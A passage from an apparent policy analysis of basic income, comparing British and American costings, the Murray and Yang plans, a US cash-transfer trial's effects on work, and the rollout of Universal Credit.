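| Losers | Compensated in the poorest fifth | Not compensated | Choice |
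| Change in how much people work | None | None | Fact, but unknown |

Nearly all the differences between the two costings are choices that voters could make either way. The main factual uncertainty is how people would react to the taxes, which neither simulation models. Widerquist and Arndt expect such reactions to change their results substantially. Finland's trial provides little evidence on this because it left taxes unchanged.

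Both costings also use jobs and wages as recorded in the survey. If a single adult earning £30,000 lost their job to automation, the gross cost of Widerquist and Arndt's scheme would stay the same, but its net cost would rise by £8,040 and it would have one fewer net contributor.

### Is net cost the true burden?

Widerquist and Arndt argue that gross cost is close to meaningless, because it costs people nothing to give themselves a pound. They accuse earlier critics of exaggerating the cost several times over, and criticize Martinelli's earlier work for neglecting the issue.

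In the trilemma article, Martinelli agrees that gross cost is misleading, but he objects that the tax rates needed to collect the money do economic harm if they discourage people from working or investing. If the single adult who earns £16,080 and breaks even halved their hours, their income would fall by £4,020 under the 50% tax, compared with about £6,400 under the 2019–20 rules. Working the second half of the week therefore adds more than a third less to this person's income under the 50% tax, although their net cost to the government at full hours is zero.

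The effect can go the other way for people on benefits. In *UBI-eh?*, Chrisp, Pearce and colleagues (2025) calculate that a Universal Credit claimant who also pays tax loses about 68% of any extra earnings. A flat 50% rate would let many such people keep more of what they earn. It would not help everyone who keeps a housing benefit, because they would lose some of that benefit as well as paying the tax, which would push the combined rate above 85% over a small range of earnings.

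The Institute for Fiscal Studies (IFS), a British research institute, sides with the critics. In *The economics of a Universal Basic Income* (2025), it estimates that paying every working-age adult about £400 a month would cost over £200 billion a year, more than the budget of the National Health Service. The IFS accepts that recipients would pay much of the tax themselves, but argues that higher taxes would undo the gain in work incentives. This argument is too sweeping for claimants who now lose 68% of their extra earnings, but fair for the many workers who receive no benefits and lose 28%.

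Net cost also doesn't show who would be worse off. Widerquist and Arndt's scheme keeps most disability benefits, but people outside the poorest fifth who lose a pension or a tax credit have no guarantee that they will be fully compensated. To judge whether the scheme would work, a finance ministry would need to know the tax rates and how many people would be worse off, as well as the net cost.

### Paying a smaller amount beside existing benefits

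Many British proposals accept Martinelli's third option and keep most benefits in place. The Citizen's Basic Income Trust, a charity, published a scheme for 2018–19 that would pay most working-age adults £65 a week and pensioners £40 on top of their state pension. *Universal Basic Income is affordable and feasible* (Reed, Johnson and colleagues, 2023) is a direct reply to Martinelli. Its starter scheme would pay £63 a week to each adult under 65 and £41 for each child.

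Cutting the tax-free allowance from £12,570 to £750 pays for much of the scheme. The cut costs a worker on the basic 20% rate £2,364 a year, while the basic income is worth £3,276. Other rises in income tax and National Insurance take back some of the difference. The scheme leaves the government's deficit unchanged and reduces child poverty from 27.3% to 12.5%.

Just over half of all families and single adults lose money. None are in the poorest tenth, but higher taxes leave 33% of the second-poorest tenth and 49% of the third worse off. About half of these losers lose less than 5% of their income. Reed and colleagues estimate that transitional protection for the poorest three tenths would cost £2.4 billion a year. That is cheap for a reform of this size, but the payments would add another means-tested calculation to a system a basic income was supposed to simplify.

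Reed and colleagues also modelled a payment high enough for what members of the public define as a socially acceptable standard of living. Funding it through income tax alone would require rates of 65%, 85% and 95%. They concede this gives some support to Martinelli's view that generous schemes are unaffordable, but suggest better health would recover part of the cost over time.

Their later figures suggest that recovery would be small. In *Estimating the effects of Basic Income schemes on mental and physical health*, Reed, Johnson and colleagues (2024) put the savings on treating depression at £126 million a year for an updated starter scheme and about £1 billion for the most generous one. In the 2023 costing, the most generous scheme left a deficit of £284 billion before the extra income tax rises. Savings on physical illness could be larger, but they are harder to estimate.

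The 2025 simulation by Chrisp and colleagues goes further towards the existing system. It keeps Universal Credit and makes six changes, which they describe as steps towards a basic income:

- ending the test on savings;
- cutting the withdrawal rate from 55% to 40%;
- raising the basic allowance to £138 a week for a single person and £230 for a couple;
- paying child benefit to high earners in full;
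- ending the rule that limits support to two children;
- raising child benefit to £34.50 a week for every child.

Under the rules for 2025–26, the package would cost £40 billion a year. The government could pay for it by adding three percentage points to the basic rate of income tax and six to the higher rates. Before those tax rises, poverty would fall from 20.4% to 15.9%, and child poverty from 28.4% to 17.4%. Pensioner poverty would rise from 20.7% to 23.8%, mainly because higher incomes among younger people would raise the poverty line.

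This costs far less in new taxes than any of Martinelli's schemes because the money goes mainly to families on low and middle incomes. But lower withdrawal rates are hard to confine to the people who need them. Existing claimants who pay tax would lose 57% of their extra earnings instead of 68%. The lower rate and higher allowance would also bring more workers into Universal Credit, and those who now lose 28% of each extra pound would lose 57% instead.

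## Two American plans: abolish existing programmes, or let people choose

The British schemes all keep at least some existing benefits, such as help with rent. Charles Murray, a libertarian political scientist at the American Enterprise Institute think tank, proposed cancelling almost all American benefits, including pensions and public health insurance. Andrew Yang, an entrepreneur who sought the Democratic nomination for president in 2020, proposed keeping them and letting people trade some of them for a basic income.

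### Murray's grant

Murray's *In Our Hands* (2006) proposed $10,000 a year for every citizen aged 21 or over, of which $3,000 would go on health insurance. People who earn up to $25,000 keep the whole grant. A 20% surtax on earnings between $25,000 and $50,000 takes back up to half of it, so everyone keeps at least $5,000. The surtax depends on each person's own earnings, so someone without a job gets the full grant even if their spouse is rich.

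The 2016 edition raised the grant to $13,000, again with $3,000 for health insurance. The legal scholar Daniel Hemel writes in his review, *Bringing the Basic Income Back to Earth*, that this grant falls to $6,500 as earnings rise from $30,000 to $60,000.

In exchange, a constitutional amendment would bar federal, state and local governments from giving benefits to some citizens and not others. This would end Social Security (the state pension system), Medicare (health insurance for older people), Medicaid (health insurance for people on low incomes), food stamps, unemployment insurance and farm subsidies. Schools, roads and the postal service would stay.

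Murray's sums for 2002 are as follows.

| Item | Billions of dollars |
|---|---|
| $10,000 for each of 202.3 million adults | 2,023 |
| Surtax from people earning $50,000 or more | −183 |
| Surtax from people earning $25,000 to $50,000 | −100 |
| **Cost of the grant** | **1,740** |
| Means-tested programmes | −522 |
| Social Security, Medicare, unemployment insurance and workers' compensation | −800 |
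| Subsidies to farms, companies and other groups | −63 |
| **Shortfall** | **355** |

He proposed no tax to fill the gap, because he expected it to close by itself. The grant's total cost would rise by about 1% a year as the population grew, while official forecasts put the growth in Medicare's cost at 7.2% a year. He projected that the grant would cost less than the existing system from 2011, and $549 billion a year less by 2020. Much of that saving comes from replacing health insurance, which was getting more expensive, with a fixed amount of cash, so patients would bear the rising medical bills instead of the government.

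In his essay *A plan to replace the welfare state* (2006), Murray argues that government has taken over tasks that used to give purpose to families and neighbourhoods. This concerned him more than saving money. If everyone had a known income, friends could pool their grants, relatives could expect something in return for their help, and a judge could take child support from an absent father's bank account. These effects depend on people having no other government help. In a 2016 article quoted by The Washington Times, he warned that adding a basic income to existing programmes would be as destructive as its critics feared.

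Murray also expected the grant to pay for old age. Someone who invests $2,000 of it every year for 45 years, at 4% above inflation, ends up with about $253,000, enough to buy an income of roughly $20,500 a year. He considered 4% cautious because American shares returned at least 4.3% a year above inflation over every 45-year period from 1801 to 2001. But that record is for a single sum invested at the start of each period. Someone who saves each year holds much of the money for a far shorter time, and returns over short periods vary more.

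After paying $3,000 for health insurance and putting $2,000 towards retirement, a person whose work had disappeared would have $5,000 of the $10,000 left to live on each year.

### Buying people out of Social Security

About 184 million people paid into Social Security in 2024, and about 68 million drew benefits that September, according to the Social Security Administration. Workers' pensions depend on what they earned over their careers. The Supreme Court ruled in *Flemming v. Nestor* (1960) that workers have no accrued property right to these benefits, so Congress could legally cut them. Many people have still planned their retirement around them, and Murray agrees that a reform would have to compensate anyone who would lose money.

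He suggests lump sums. His hardest case is a couple who are both 50 and have always had high earnings. Under the existing system they can expect retirement benefits worth $58,700 a year, counting Medicare at $7,000 each. Under his plan they would have $27,200, even if they invested every dollar of the grant until they retired. To make up the difference, the government would have to give them about $214,000 straight away.

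Murray regards this as affordable because the government would no longer owe them their old benefits, which have a present value of about $370,000. But it would owe them the grant instead, which has a present value of about $183,000. The government would therefore save about $187,000 but pay out $214,000, before spending anything on their health insurance between 50 and 65. Murray replies that affluent couples would expect returns of 7% and value Medicare less, so some might accept as little as $87,000. Those couples would then bear the risk of a bad stock market shortly before retirement.

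Younger people would be much cheaper to move to a basic income. Murray calculates that nearly everyone up to their mid-thirties would gain without a lump sum, as would single-earner couples into their fifties. He admits that the short-term costs would be huge and that a proper estimate would take a team of economists months. The government would have to pay the lump sums at once, while the savings would arrive over several decades.

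### Yang's choice

Yang's "Freedom Dividend" would have paid $1,000 a month to every citizen over 18. His campaign, Yang 2020, justified it in *The Freedom Dividend, Defined* with a forecast that one in three American workers risked losing their jobs to technology within 12 years. WNYC reported in *A Game Changer* that Yang told voters the money was not meant to replace work entirely and that he did not want to abolish existing programmes.

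People on certain benefits would choose between those benefits and the $1,000. Other benefits would continue alongside it.

| Could be combined with the $1,000 | Would have to be given up for it |
|---|---|
| Social Security pensions | Food stamps |
| Social Security Disability Insurance, for disabled people with a work record | Supplemental Security Income, for disabled and older people on low incomes |
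| Disability payments to veterans | Temporary Assistance for Needy Families, the main cash welfare programme |
| Medicare and other health programmes | Food aid for mothers and young children |
| Housing assistance | Help with heating bills |
| Unemployment insurance | |

The campaign set out the rules for pensions, veterans and disability. Yang explained the treatment of health care, housing, food stamps and heating to a supporter in New Hampshire, according to CBS News. The remaining entries come from *There Is No Policy Proposal More Progressive than Andrew Yang's Freedom Dividend*, a defence of the plan by the basic income advocate Scott Santens. Mother Jones, in *What Andrew Yang's Universal Basic Income Would Actually Look Like* (2019), reported that people might also have to give up Social Security and housing aid, which contradicts both the campaign and Yang's answer.

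The campaign drew a line close to the one the ILO and the World Bank draw, with a basic income replacing social assistance but not social insurance. It reasoned that people had paid for their Social Security pensions, so the money was already theirs.

Letting people choose protects them from losing benefits, but not from the plan's taxes. Yang wanted a 10% value-added tax (VAT), a tax on sales of goods and services, with exemptions for staples such as groceries and clothing. Someone who received $1,100 a month in food stamps and disability payments would keep them, receive nothing new and pay higher prices. Before VAT, someone with $800 in benefits would gain $200 a month, and someone with none would gain the full $1,000. The people who rely most on means-tested benefits would therefore gain the least.

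### Where the money would come from

Two economists, Hoynes and Rothstein (2019), in *Universal Basic Income in the US and Advanced Countries*, put the gross cost of $12,000 a year for every adult resident at about $3 trillion, or 75% of all federal spending in 2017. Yang's plan would cost a little less because only citizens would qualify. His campaign listed these sources of money:

- $500–600 billion that the government already spent on welfare, food stamps, disability and similar programmes;
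- $100–200 billion or more from lower spending on emergency health care, prisons and homelessness;
- $800 billion from VAT;
- $800–900 billion in extra tax revenue from economic growth;
- the rest from taxes on high earners, financial transactions and carbon emissions.

The first item is probably too high, since some disability spending would continue alongside the $1,000. The fourth, revenue from growth, is even weaker. The campaign expected the payment to enlarge the economy by $2.5 trillion and counted on collecting about a third of that in tax, when total federal spending was only about a fifth of the economy. Without that revenue, the first three sources leave a gap of well over $1 trillion for the taxes on high earners, transactions and carbon to fill.

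Hoynes and Rothstein also show that the funding of a plan depends heavily on whether it cancels Social Security, Medicare and Medicaid. The main American transfer programmes cost about $2.3 trillion a year, and those three account for more than three quarters of it. If they stay, cancelling all the others pays for only about a fifth of a $12,000 basic income. Murray's plan comes close to balancing because it cancels all three, while Yang's keeps them and so needs large new taxes.

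Even so, Hoynes and Rothstein do not find that Murray's plan would pay for itself. They attribute the disagreement partly to different estimates of programme costs and partly to the many smaller items he would abolish, such as federal student loans and public hospitals. His grant also costs less than their $12,000 payment because it shrinks as earnings rise and excludes people under 21.

They then used a national household survey for 2016 to see who receives the money now. Excluding health insurance and adjusted for household size, transfers averaged $12,600 per person in households with someone aged 62 or over, $8,000 in those with a disabled member, $2,200 in those with children and $500 in the rest. A flat payment funded from these programmes would move money from older and disabled people to everyone else.

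The average household with someone over 65 received $17,400 from Social Security, plus health insurance worth $12,900. Replacing both with a basic income of the usual size would cut the average older person's transfers by more than a third. The actual losses may be larger, because people tend to under-report their benefits in surveys and Hoynes and Rothstein did not correct for this.

The same figures show a large gap in the existing system. Households with no earnings and no children, older people or disabled members received only about $2,000 per person on average, and most received less than $250. A worker who lost a job to AI and ran out of unemployment insurance could easily end up in this group, and would gain from either plan. Yang's plan would also pay people over 65, who account for about a fifth of the $3 trillion and are less likely to depend on a job.

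### A lone parent under both plans

In this example, a lone parent with two children works full time at the federal minimum wage of $7.25 an hour and earns $15,080 a year. The family receives food stamps and two tax credits that top up the earnings of low-paid parents. The table uses benefit rates from the mid-2010s, mostly from Hemel, and the 2016 version of Murray's grant.

| Dollars a year | Existing system | Murray | Yang, if tax credits continue | Yang, if the parent gives them up |
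|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food stamps (average amount) | 4,500 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Earned income tax credit | 5,572 | 0 | 5,572 | 0 |
| Child tax credit | 1,812 | 0 | 1,812 | 0 |
| Basic income, minus Murray's $3,000 for health insurance | 0 | 10,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| **Total** | **11,884** | **10,000** | **19,384** | **12,000** |

Under Murray's plan the family loses about $1,900 in cash, as well as Medicaid. Hemel puts average federal spending on Medicaid in 2011 at $3,247 for each adult and $2,463 for each child, or about $8,200 for a family of this size. The family may not value Medicaid at its full cost, but Hemel found that the $3,000 that replaces it would not buy even basic catastrophic cover for a family of three in Illinois. Such cover also left the family to pay the first several thousand dollars of any treatment.

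A parent with no job and only food stamps would do better. Murray's grant would bring nearly $3,900 more than the maximum of $6,132 in food stamps, although this family too would lose Medicaid. The parent with a job loses more cash because both tax credits go only to people with earnings. Murray acknowledges that some single mothers without jobs would also be worse off, and that all single mothers under 21 would be, because they are too young for the grant.

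Under Yang's plan, the result depends on whether the family keeps its tax credits. He said that people would give up "cash and cash like benefits", which may or may not include the credits. If the credits continue, the family gains $7,500 before VAT, and VAT could cost it at most about $3,000. If the parent has to give them up, the family gains only $116 before VAT and would lose money after it. The parent would then do better to keep the old benefits, but would still pay the VAT.

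Neither plan pays anything for children. Hemel points out that for the cost of paying $1,000 a month to each adult aged 18 to 64, the government could pay $724 a month to everyone under 65, including children. A single parent with two children would then receive about $26,000 a year instead of $12,000.

### States and health insurance

States run much of the American benefits system and pay for some of it. State and local governments supplied $134 billion of the $522 billion that Murray counts for means-tested programmes in 2002. If they kept that money, the shortfall in his plan would grow from $355 billion to $489 billion. His proposed constitutional amendment would direct these funds to the grant, but he does not specify how the federal government would collect them. Three quarters of the states would also have to approve the amendment.

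Yang's plan avoids this fight but would need constant co-operation between the states and the federal government. States run food stamps and cash welfare, so whichever federal office paid the $1,000 would have to know every month who was still claiming in each state. Food stamps go to households, while the basic income would go to individuals, so the law would have to specify whether children keep their share of food stamps when a parent switches to the basic income.

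Health insurance is a bigger problem for Murray. He believes insurers could cover everyone for about $3,000 a year each if people started at 21 and paid the same premium for life, because they would pay in for decades before they needed expensive care. This would not help people who are already old. By his figures, Medicare spent about $6,400 per member in 2002. Hoynes and Rothstein add that many older people have existing illnesses, so even a market that sold insurance at average cost would be difficult to create.

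### What $1,000 a month did to work

Murray's costing assumes that earnings would not change, while Yang's campaign predicted that more than four million extra people would work. American trials offer some evidence on how a basic income affects work. *What Can We Learn from Guaranteed Basic Income Pilots* (Corinth and Mayhew, 2026) counted at least 122 local pilots between 2017 and 2025, which paid $481 million to more than 40,000 people, but only 30 of them were randomised.

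A trial conducted with the non-profit research group OpenResearch made one of the largest payments. OpenAI provided $24 million of the almost $40 million participants received, according to the University of Toronto's *Eva Vivalt leads landmark basic income study*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has often argued that people may need a basic income if AI takes over their work.

*The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt, Rhodes and colleagues, 2024) reports the trial's effects on work. The trial enrolled 3,000 people aged 21 to 40 in Texas and Illinois, with household incomes up to three times the official poverty line. A randomly chosen third received $1,000 a month for three years, from November 2020 to October 2023. The others received $50 a month, which helped keep them answering surveys. Household income averaged about $29,900 before the trial, so the larger payment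 was worth an extra 40%.

By the later part of the trial, which the main estimates weight most heavily, the higher-paid group worked less than the comparison group:

- 4.1 percentage points fewer of them had a job.
- They worked about 1.3 hours less a week, and their partners cut their hours by a similar amount.
- Their own yearly income, leaving out the payments, was about $1,800 lower.
- Household income was about $3,200 lower, or 28 cents for each extra dollar that the trial paid.

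Households were still about $8,200 a year better off. The size of the employment effect is uncertain, since the estimate is 2.3 percentage points using surveys alone and 6.6 using employers' records alone. Participants spent most of the freed time on leisure, although Yang's campaign had claimed that only new mothers and students work less when they receive cash. Vivalt and colleagues found no improvement in the quality of participants' jobs and no significant rise in degrees or new businesses.

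Hours fell by roughly 4 to 6%. Hoynes and Rothstein had predicted from earlier research that a $12,000 basic income would reduce hours by only 1.6 to 3.3%, before counting any effect of the taxes. The trial covered only younger adults on low incomes, for whom $12,000 is a bigger share of income, so the average fall nationally might be smaller.

A permanent payment could have a larger effect, because few people would give up a career for three years of $1,000 a month. It could also have a smaller effect, because some participants may have taken time off while the money lasted and planned to work more later. The differences in work grew during the trial, then seemed to narrow near the end, when participants were looking harder for jobs.

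The trial also had no new taxes. Murray's tax tables show that a single person who earned $30,000 in 2005 kept about 60 cents of an extra dollar, after income tax and both the worker's and the employer's payroll taxes. His surtax would have reduced that to 40 cents. Hoynes and Rothstein estimate that gradually withdrawing a $12,000 payment from people on above-average incomes would cut total hours worked by about 3%, on top of the effect of the payment itself.

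The trial also did not replace existing benefits. Illinois passed a law so that participants would not lose food stamps, cash welfare, child care support or Medicaid, while Texas protected only Medicaid and help with energy bills. Cancelling the earned income tax credit, as Murray proposes, might reduce work further. The credit pays a low-earning parent of two 40 cents for each dollar earned, and Hoynes and Rothstein cite research in which an extra $1,000 of credit raised employment among less-educated single mothers by 7.4 percentage points.

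The organisers excluded anyone who received disability insurance or lived in public housing, and anyone whose household received Supplemental Security Income, so that the payments would not cause people to lose essential benefits. The results therefore cannot show how these groups would manage if a basic income replaced their benefits, or how many would choose to switch. A local trial of 1,000 payments is also too small to affect wages or prices, but either national plan might. Evidence from Alaska, which pays a much smaller dividend to nearly all its residents, suggests that extra spending can create jobs that offset some of the fall in work.

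## Universal Credit: merging six British benefits into one

Murray and Yang never had the chance to carry out their plans, but Britain has spent sixteen years on a smaller one, Universal Credit. It combines six benefits for working-age people on low incomes into a single monthly payment. It is not a basic income, because it is means-tested and many claimants have to look for work. But it provides evidence of how long it takes to close old benefits and move millions of people to a new one.

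### A seven-year plan that took more than fifteen

The six old benefits were Income Support, Jobseeker's Allowance, Employment and Support Allowance (for people whose health limits their work), Housing Benefit and two tax credits, which topped up the incomes of low-paid workers and parents. Universal Credit replaced only the means-tested versions of the two allowances. The Department for Work and Pensions, the tax authority and local councils each ran part of the old system. Even this merger was incomplete, because councils kept control of help with local tax.

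The government announced Universal Credit in 2010 and planned to move eight million households onto it by October 2017, according to *Progress in implementing Universal Credit* (2024), a report by the National Audit Office, Parliament's spending watchdog. Parliament passed the law in March 2012. The first claims came in April 2013 from single people in Ashton-under-Lyne who did not need help with rent. Only 2,150 people had signed up by the end of September. The department had to restart the programme that year, and the completion date then changed repeatedly.

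| Date of decision | Planned completion | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | October 2017 | First plan |
| 2016 | March 2022 | Earlier problems with management and technology |
| June 2018 | March 2023 | New rules on transitional protection |
| October 2018 | December 2023 | More time to prepare for higher numbers |
| July 2019 | September 2024 | Fewer people than expected had moved after a change in their circumstances |
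| November 2022 | March 2025 | The pandemic and other economic changes |
| November 2022 | April 2028, for most people on Employment and Support Allowance | Lower spending on benefits |

The last delay was deliberate. The department estimated that 51% of people on Employment and Support Allowance would gain an average of about £130 a month from the move, so postponing it would save almost £1 billion over four years. The Office for Budget Responsibility, the official forecaster, certified the estimate. The government later dropped this delay and began sending these claimants notices in 2024.

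By the end of March 2026, only 1,131 people were still moving from the old benefits to Universal Credit, according to the Department for Work and Pensions' *Completing the move to Universal Credit* (2026). The Resolution Foundation's *8.4 million people now claim Universal Credit* (2026) reports that about 15 million people live in families that receive it. Councils still have to run Housing Benefit because pensioners and people in supported or temporary housing can claim it. There were 1.5 million Housing Benefit claims in November 2025, according to the department's *DWP benefit statistics* (2026).

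In December 2023 the department put the total cost of introducing Universal Credit at £2.9 billion, up from £2.0 billion in its 2018 plan. New checks for fraud and error accounted for £415 million of the increase, and running the programme for longer added £219 million. The estimate excluded most of the cost of moving people from Employment and Support Allowance. By 2018 the auditors saw no practical alternative to continuing, although they considered the programme's value for money unproven.

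The department opened Universal Credit to new claims before it moved most existing claimants, and by the end of 2018 new claimants could use it everywhere. When the pandemic closed much of the economy in spring 2020, 2.9 million people were already on the benefit, and 2.4 million claims arrived in under three months. Staff processed them online and suspended some checks. The department believes it could not have paid people so promptly through the old benefits. Overpayments from fraud and error rose from 9.4% of spending in 2019–20 to 14.7% in 2021–22. The unfinished transfer did little harm in this emergency, because people who had not yet been moved still had their old benefits, and those who had just lost their jobs could claim Universal Credit.

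### How a household moves

Some people move because they expect to gain, and others because a change in their lives means that they need a new claim. For everyone else, the department arranges the move in these steps:

1. It sends a notice that the old benefit will stop in three months, followed by reminders.
2. The household makes a new claim, usually online. It can ask for more time, but nobody transfers automatically.
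3. Staff check identity, children, earnings and housing costs.
4. The department stops the old benefit, or tells the tax authority or local council to stop it.
5. Staff compare the old and new amounts and add transitional protection if the new one is lower.
6. The first payment arrives within five weeks of the claim, minus any instalment on old debts.

The wait, originally six weeks, exists because Universal Credit depends on earnings in the month just ended. People who cannot manage can ask for an advance, but they must repay it from later payments. Some fell behind with their rent while they waited. In May 2019 about a million people were receiving less than their full entitlement, often because they were repaying these advances.

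Many claimants also bring debts from the old system. Tax credits usually depended on the previous year's income, so a family whose earnings rose could receive too much for months and then have to pay it back. The National Audit Office reports that 80% of tax credit claimants were expected to bring such a debt, and that the average since 2019–20 was £1,222. To recover debts, the department could deduct up to 40% of the basic allowance until April 2021, then up to 25%, and since April 2025 up to 15%. At the 15% limit, a claimant with an allowance of £400 a month would repay £60 a month and clear the average debt in about 20 months.

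Transitional protection shrinks over time. Suppose a family had £900 a month in old benefits and qualifies for £800 of Universal Credit, so it receives a £100 top-up. If the government raises its Universal Credit to £830 the next year, the top-up falls to £70 and the family still gets £900 while prices rise. Some changes in circumstances end the top-up.

By March 2026 the department had given transitional protection to 814,703 households, 53% of those who qualified to be considered for it. The top-up averaged about £200 a month among the first 85,000. People who moved from tax credits could get Universal Credit for a year even if they had more than £16,000 in savings, which would normally disqualify them.

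This protection applies only to people who move after receiving a notice. Someone on tax credits who lost a job before the notice arrived might have to claim Universal Credit straight away, without a top-up. If a government replaced benefits under the same rule while AI was eliminating jobs, many people who lost work would also lose their protection.

### The households that never claimed

Of the 1.82 million households that received a notice, 241,064 did not make a new claim and lost their old benefit. These households included 360,030 claimants, not counting children. The department had originally expected 3% of households not to move, but 13% did not. In Northern Ireland, which ran the move separately, the figure was 12%, according to the Department for Communities' *Universal Credit quarterly publication* (2026).

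Most of them, about 195,000, had received only tax credits. The British government's *Evaluation of those invited to move to Universal Credit from tax credits* (2026) shows that 30% of households in this group did not claim Universal Credit, compared with about 4% of all other households.

Some had good reasons. They earned too much for Universal Credit, or expected so little from it that a claim was not worth the trouble. Households whose tax credits were worth at least £14,000 a year were more than twice as likely to claim as those with up to £2,000, after allowing for other differences. But a survey of people who did not claim also found a good deal of confusion and reluctance. Respondents could give several reasons:

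- 30% thought claiming was too much effort.
- 28% did not know whether they qualified.
- 26% thought they earned too much.
- 25% did not want to visit a jobcentre.
- 19% expected the department to move them automatically.

After their tax credits stopped, 61% of respondents cut their spending, 41% used savings and 32% worked more hours. Another 28% used a credit card or overdraft, and 10% missed a bill or rent payment. About 17,000 households claimed Universal Credit later, after missing the deadline for transitional protection. Their tax credits had typically been worth £6,050 a year, almost the same as for the whole group.

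In 2024 the department told the National Audit Office that it was not worried, because it had received few complaints. Few complaints are weak evidence, since people who do not understand a letter are unlikely to complain about it. The auditors objected that the department could not distinguish people who had chosen not to claim from those who had been unable to.

People on Employment and Support Allowance (ESA) did much better. Only 3% had failed to move by May 2025, though that was still 17,000 people, according to *17,000 ESA claimants fail UC migration, so far*, by the claimants' advice site Benefits and Work. People on ESA depended more on the money, and the department planned extra help before it stopped their payments. In tests of this help, staff telephoned people who had not responded, asked doctors and social services about them and arranged home visits. Benefits and Work argues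 that an automatic transfer might have kept all 17,000 on benefits.

CPAG (2024), a charity that campaigns against child poverty, points out that tax credits stopped automatically once the deadline passed. It also lists errors in transitional protection, difficulty claiming for people who could not use the internet, and refusals to extend deadlines.

### Which of these problems a basic income would avoid

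Many of the difficulties come from means-testing, but others would arise in almost any replacement.

| Task | Universal Credit | Basic income |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly earnings | Affect every payment | Matter only for tax |
| Savings and partner's income | Staff have to check | No check |
| Identity and residence | Staff check claimants | The state has to check the whole population |
| Old benefits | Have to close at the right time | Have to close at the right time |
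| Rent and disability | Extra amounts within the payment | Separate benefits, unless the plan cancels them |
| People who lose money | Transitional protection | Transitional protection, or they bear the loss |

A basic income would not depend on monthly earnings, so it could start within days of the old benefit ending, and nobody would need an advance to get through the first month. It would particularly suit self-employed people. Among tax credit households, 44% of those whose only earnings came from self-employment did not claim Universal Credit, compared with 25% of those whose only earnings were wages from an employer. In interviews, self-employed people said they worried about payments that would rise and fall each month and about proving irregular earnings.

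The government could also pay a basic income without a new claim to people whose bank details it already holds. The Department for Work and Pensions pays about 23 million people, including pensioners. But Britain has no complete register of residents, so the government would have to combine tax, benefit and other records and then look for everyone missing from them. People without a fixed address or bank account might be as hard to reach with a basic income as with Universal Credit.

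The old benefits would also have to stop at the right time. A family might have nothing to live on if a benefit stopped before the basic income started, and would be overpaid and owe money if it stopped too late. The tax authority passed £3.6 billion of tax credit debt to the department between 2016 and 2023. Ministers introducing a basic income would have to decide whether to write off such debts or deduct them from the new payment. Deductions would leave some people with less than the guaranteed amount.

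Help with rent would be a bigger problem for a basic income. A third of the households that moved to Universal Credit from tax credits alone qualified for help with housing costs, typically £490 a month, though none had been receiving Housing Benefit. A government that kept this help alongside a basic income, as in the British costings, would still have to collect information about rent, savings and household earnings.

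Other entitlements often depend on receiving a means-tested benefit. When their tax credits ended, 25% of the people surveyed lost free prescriptions, 20% lost help with energy bills and 13% lost help with other health costs. A basic income paid to everyone would not identify people on low incomes. The government could make prescriptions free for everyone, withdraw the help from people who now get it, or create a separate income test.

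Transitional protection could be more complicated under a basic income than under Universal Credit. Staff would have to compare a household's old benefits with the new payments to each adult, perhaps allowing for higher taxes, and would need a rule for couples who later separated. Universal Credit limits the work by making the comparison once and letting the top-up shrink. A basic income could do the same, but some households would then lose part of their protection before their income had caught up with prices.

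### How much administration could it save?

Universal Credit paid out £41.2 billion in 2022–23 and cost £1.29 billion to run, or 3.1% of the benefits paid. The department estimated that the old benefits would have cost £349 million more to run. At that rate, the savings would take more than eight years to cover the £2.9 billion spent on introducing Universal Credit.

Much of the saving came from automation and scale. The yearly cost per claim fell from £593 in April 2018 to £195 in April 2023, while the number of claims rose from about 505,000 to 5.1 million. The share of claims that needed intensive help finding work also fell, from 57% to 31%. A basic income would start from this cheaper system, so it could not save the same money again.

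Universal Credit's running costs of £1.29 billion, shared among 50 million adults, would give each about £26 a year, even if a basic income eliminated all of those costs and cost nothing to run. The department forecast higher running costs of £2.3 billion for 2026–27, or £46 per adult, including a programme to review millions of claims for fraud and error. The actual saving would be smaller, because someone would still have to assess rents and disabilities, answer questions and stop people from claiming under false names.

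A wider calculation gives a similar result. The department spent £319.9 billion in 2025–26, of which £311.2 billion went on pensions and benefits, according to the National Audit Office's *Department for Work & Pensions 2025-26* (2026). The remaining £8.7 billion, 2.7% of the total, covers everything else the department does, including jobcentres and child maintenance. Sharing all of it among 50 million adults would give each £3.35 a week, compared with the £60 that Martinelli's partial scheme pays working-age adults.

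Fraud and error involve more money. In 2022–23 the department overpaid £5.5 billion of Universal Credit, or 12.8% of its spending on the benefit. A basic income would prevent overpayments due to undeclared earnings or savings, but mainly by entitling the recipients to the money. It would also pay everyone with similar earnings who had never claimed, so spending would not fall.

Administrative savings were never the main financial argument for Universal Credit. In 2022 the Department for Work and Pensions expected it to bring £10.4 billion a year in net benefits, including £6.1 billion from higher employment and output and only £0.5 billion from lower running costs. The department's studies of claims from early 2018 found that single people without children were two percentage points more likely to have worked within six months than similar people on the old unemployment benefit, and single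 parents were five points more likely. The National Audit Office accepts these short-term results but found no proof that the full £10.4 billion would be achieved.

### Britain's direction in late 2026

In January 2026, half of the 8.4 million people on Universal Credit had no duty to look for work, according to *Universal Credit statistics, 29 April 2013 to 8 January 2026* (2026). That share has been rising, and ministers want more people, especially young people, to work or study. Many of those with no duty to look for work are ill, disabled or caring for someone, so their benefit is not the unconditional payment that basic income supporters want.

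The government asked Alan Milburn, a former health minister, to investigate why so many young people neither work nor study. His review, *From a Welfare State to a Working State* (Department for Work and Pensions, 2026), appeared on 17 November. Nearly a million people aged 16 to 24, or 13.5% of the age group, are not in education, employment or training (Gopal, 2026, in *The Lead Untangles*). Milburn wants to reduce the rate to 5%. It has not been below 10% this century, and few countries have reached 5% (Evans, 2026, *The Milburn Review reviewed*).

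Milburn proposes a Youth Allowance that comes with obligations, more help to find work or training, and a work allowance that lets young people earn a certain amount before their benefit falls. The review calls for £5.8 billion of extra investment and predicts savings of £6 billion in ten years. It also proposes large benefit cuts for people under 25 with health problems. *Re:Act Milburn Review* (Hill, 2026) says the changes would affect existing claimants as well as new ones. The government would therefore again have to decide how far to protect people from losses.

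The basic income movement replied within days. *A Working State Needs a Basic Income* (Lee, 2026) says that the government has backed the review, and argues that a means-tested allowance would still penalise young people for earning more. Lee sits on BIEN's executive committee but was giving a personal view. Lee argues that a basic income would also support young people who care for relatives or start a business, and would give them money that might otherwise go to new services.

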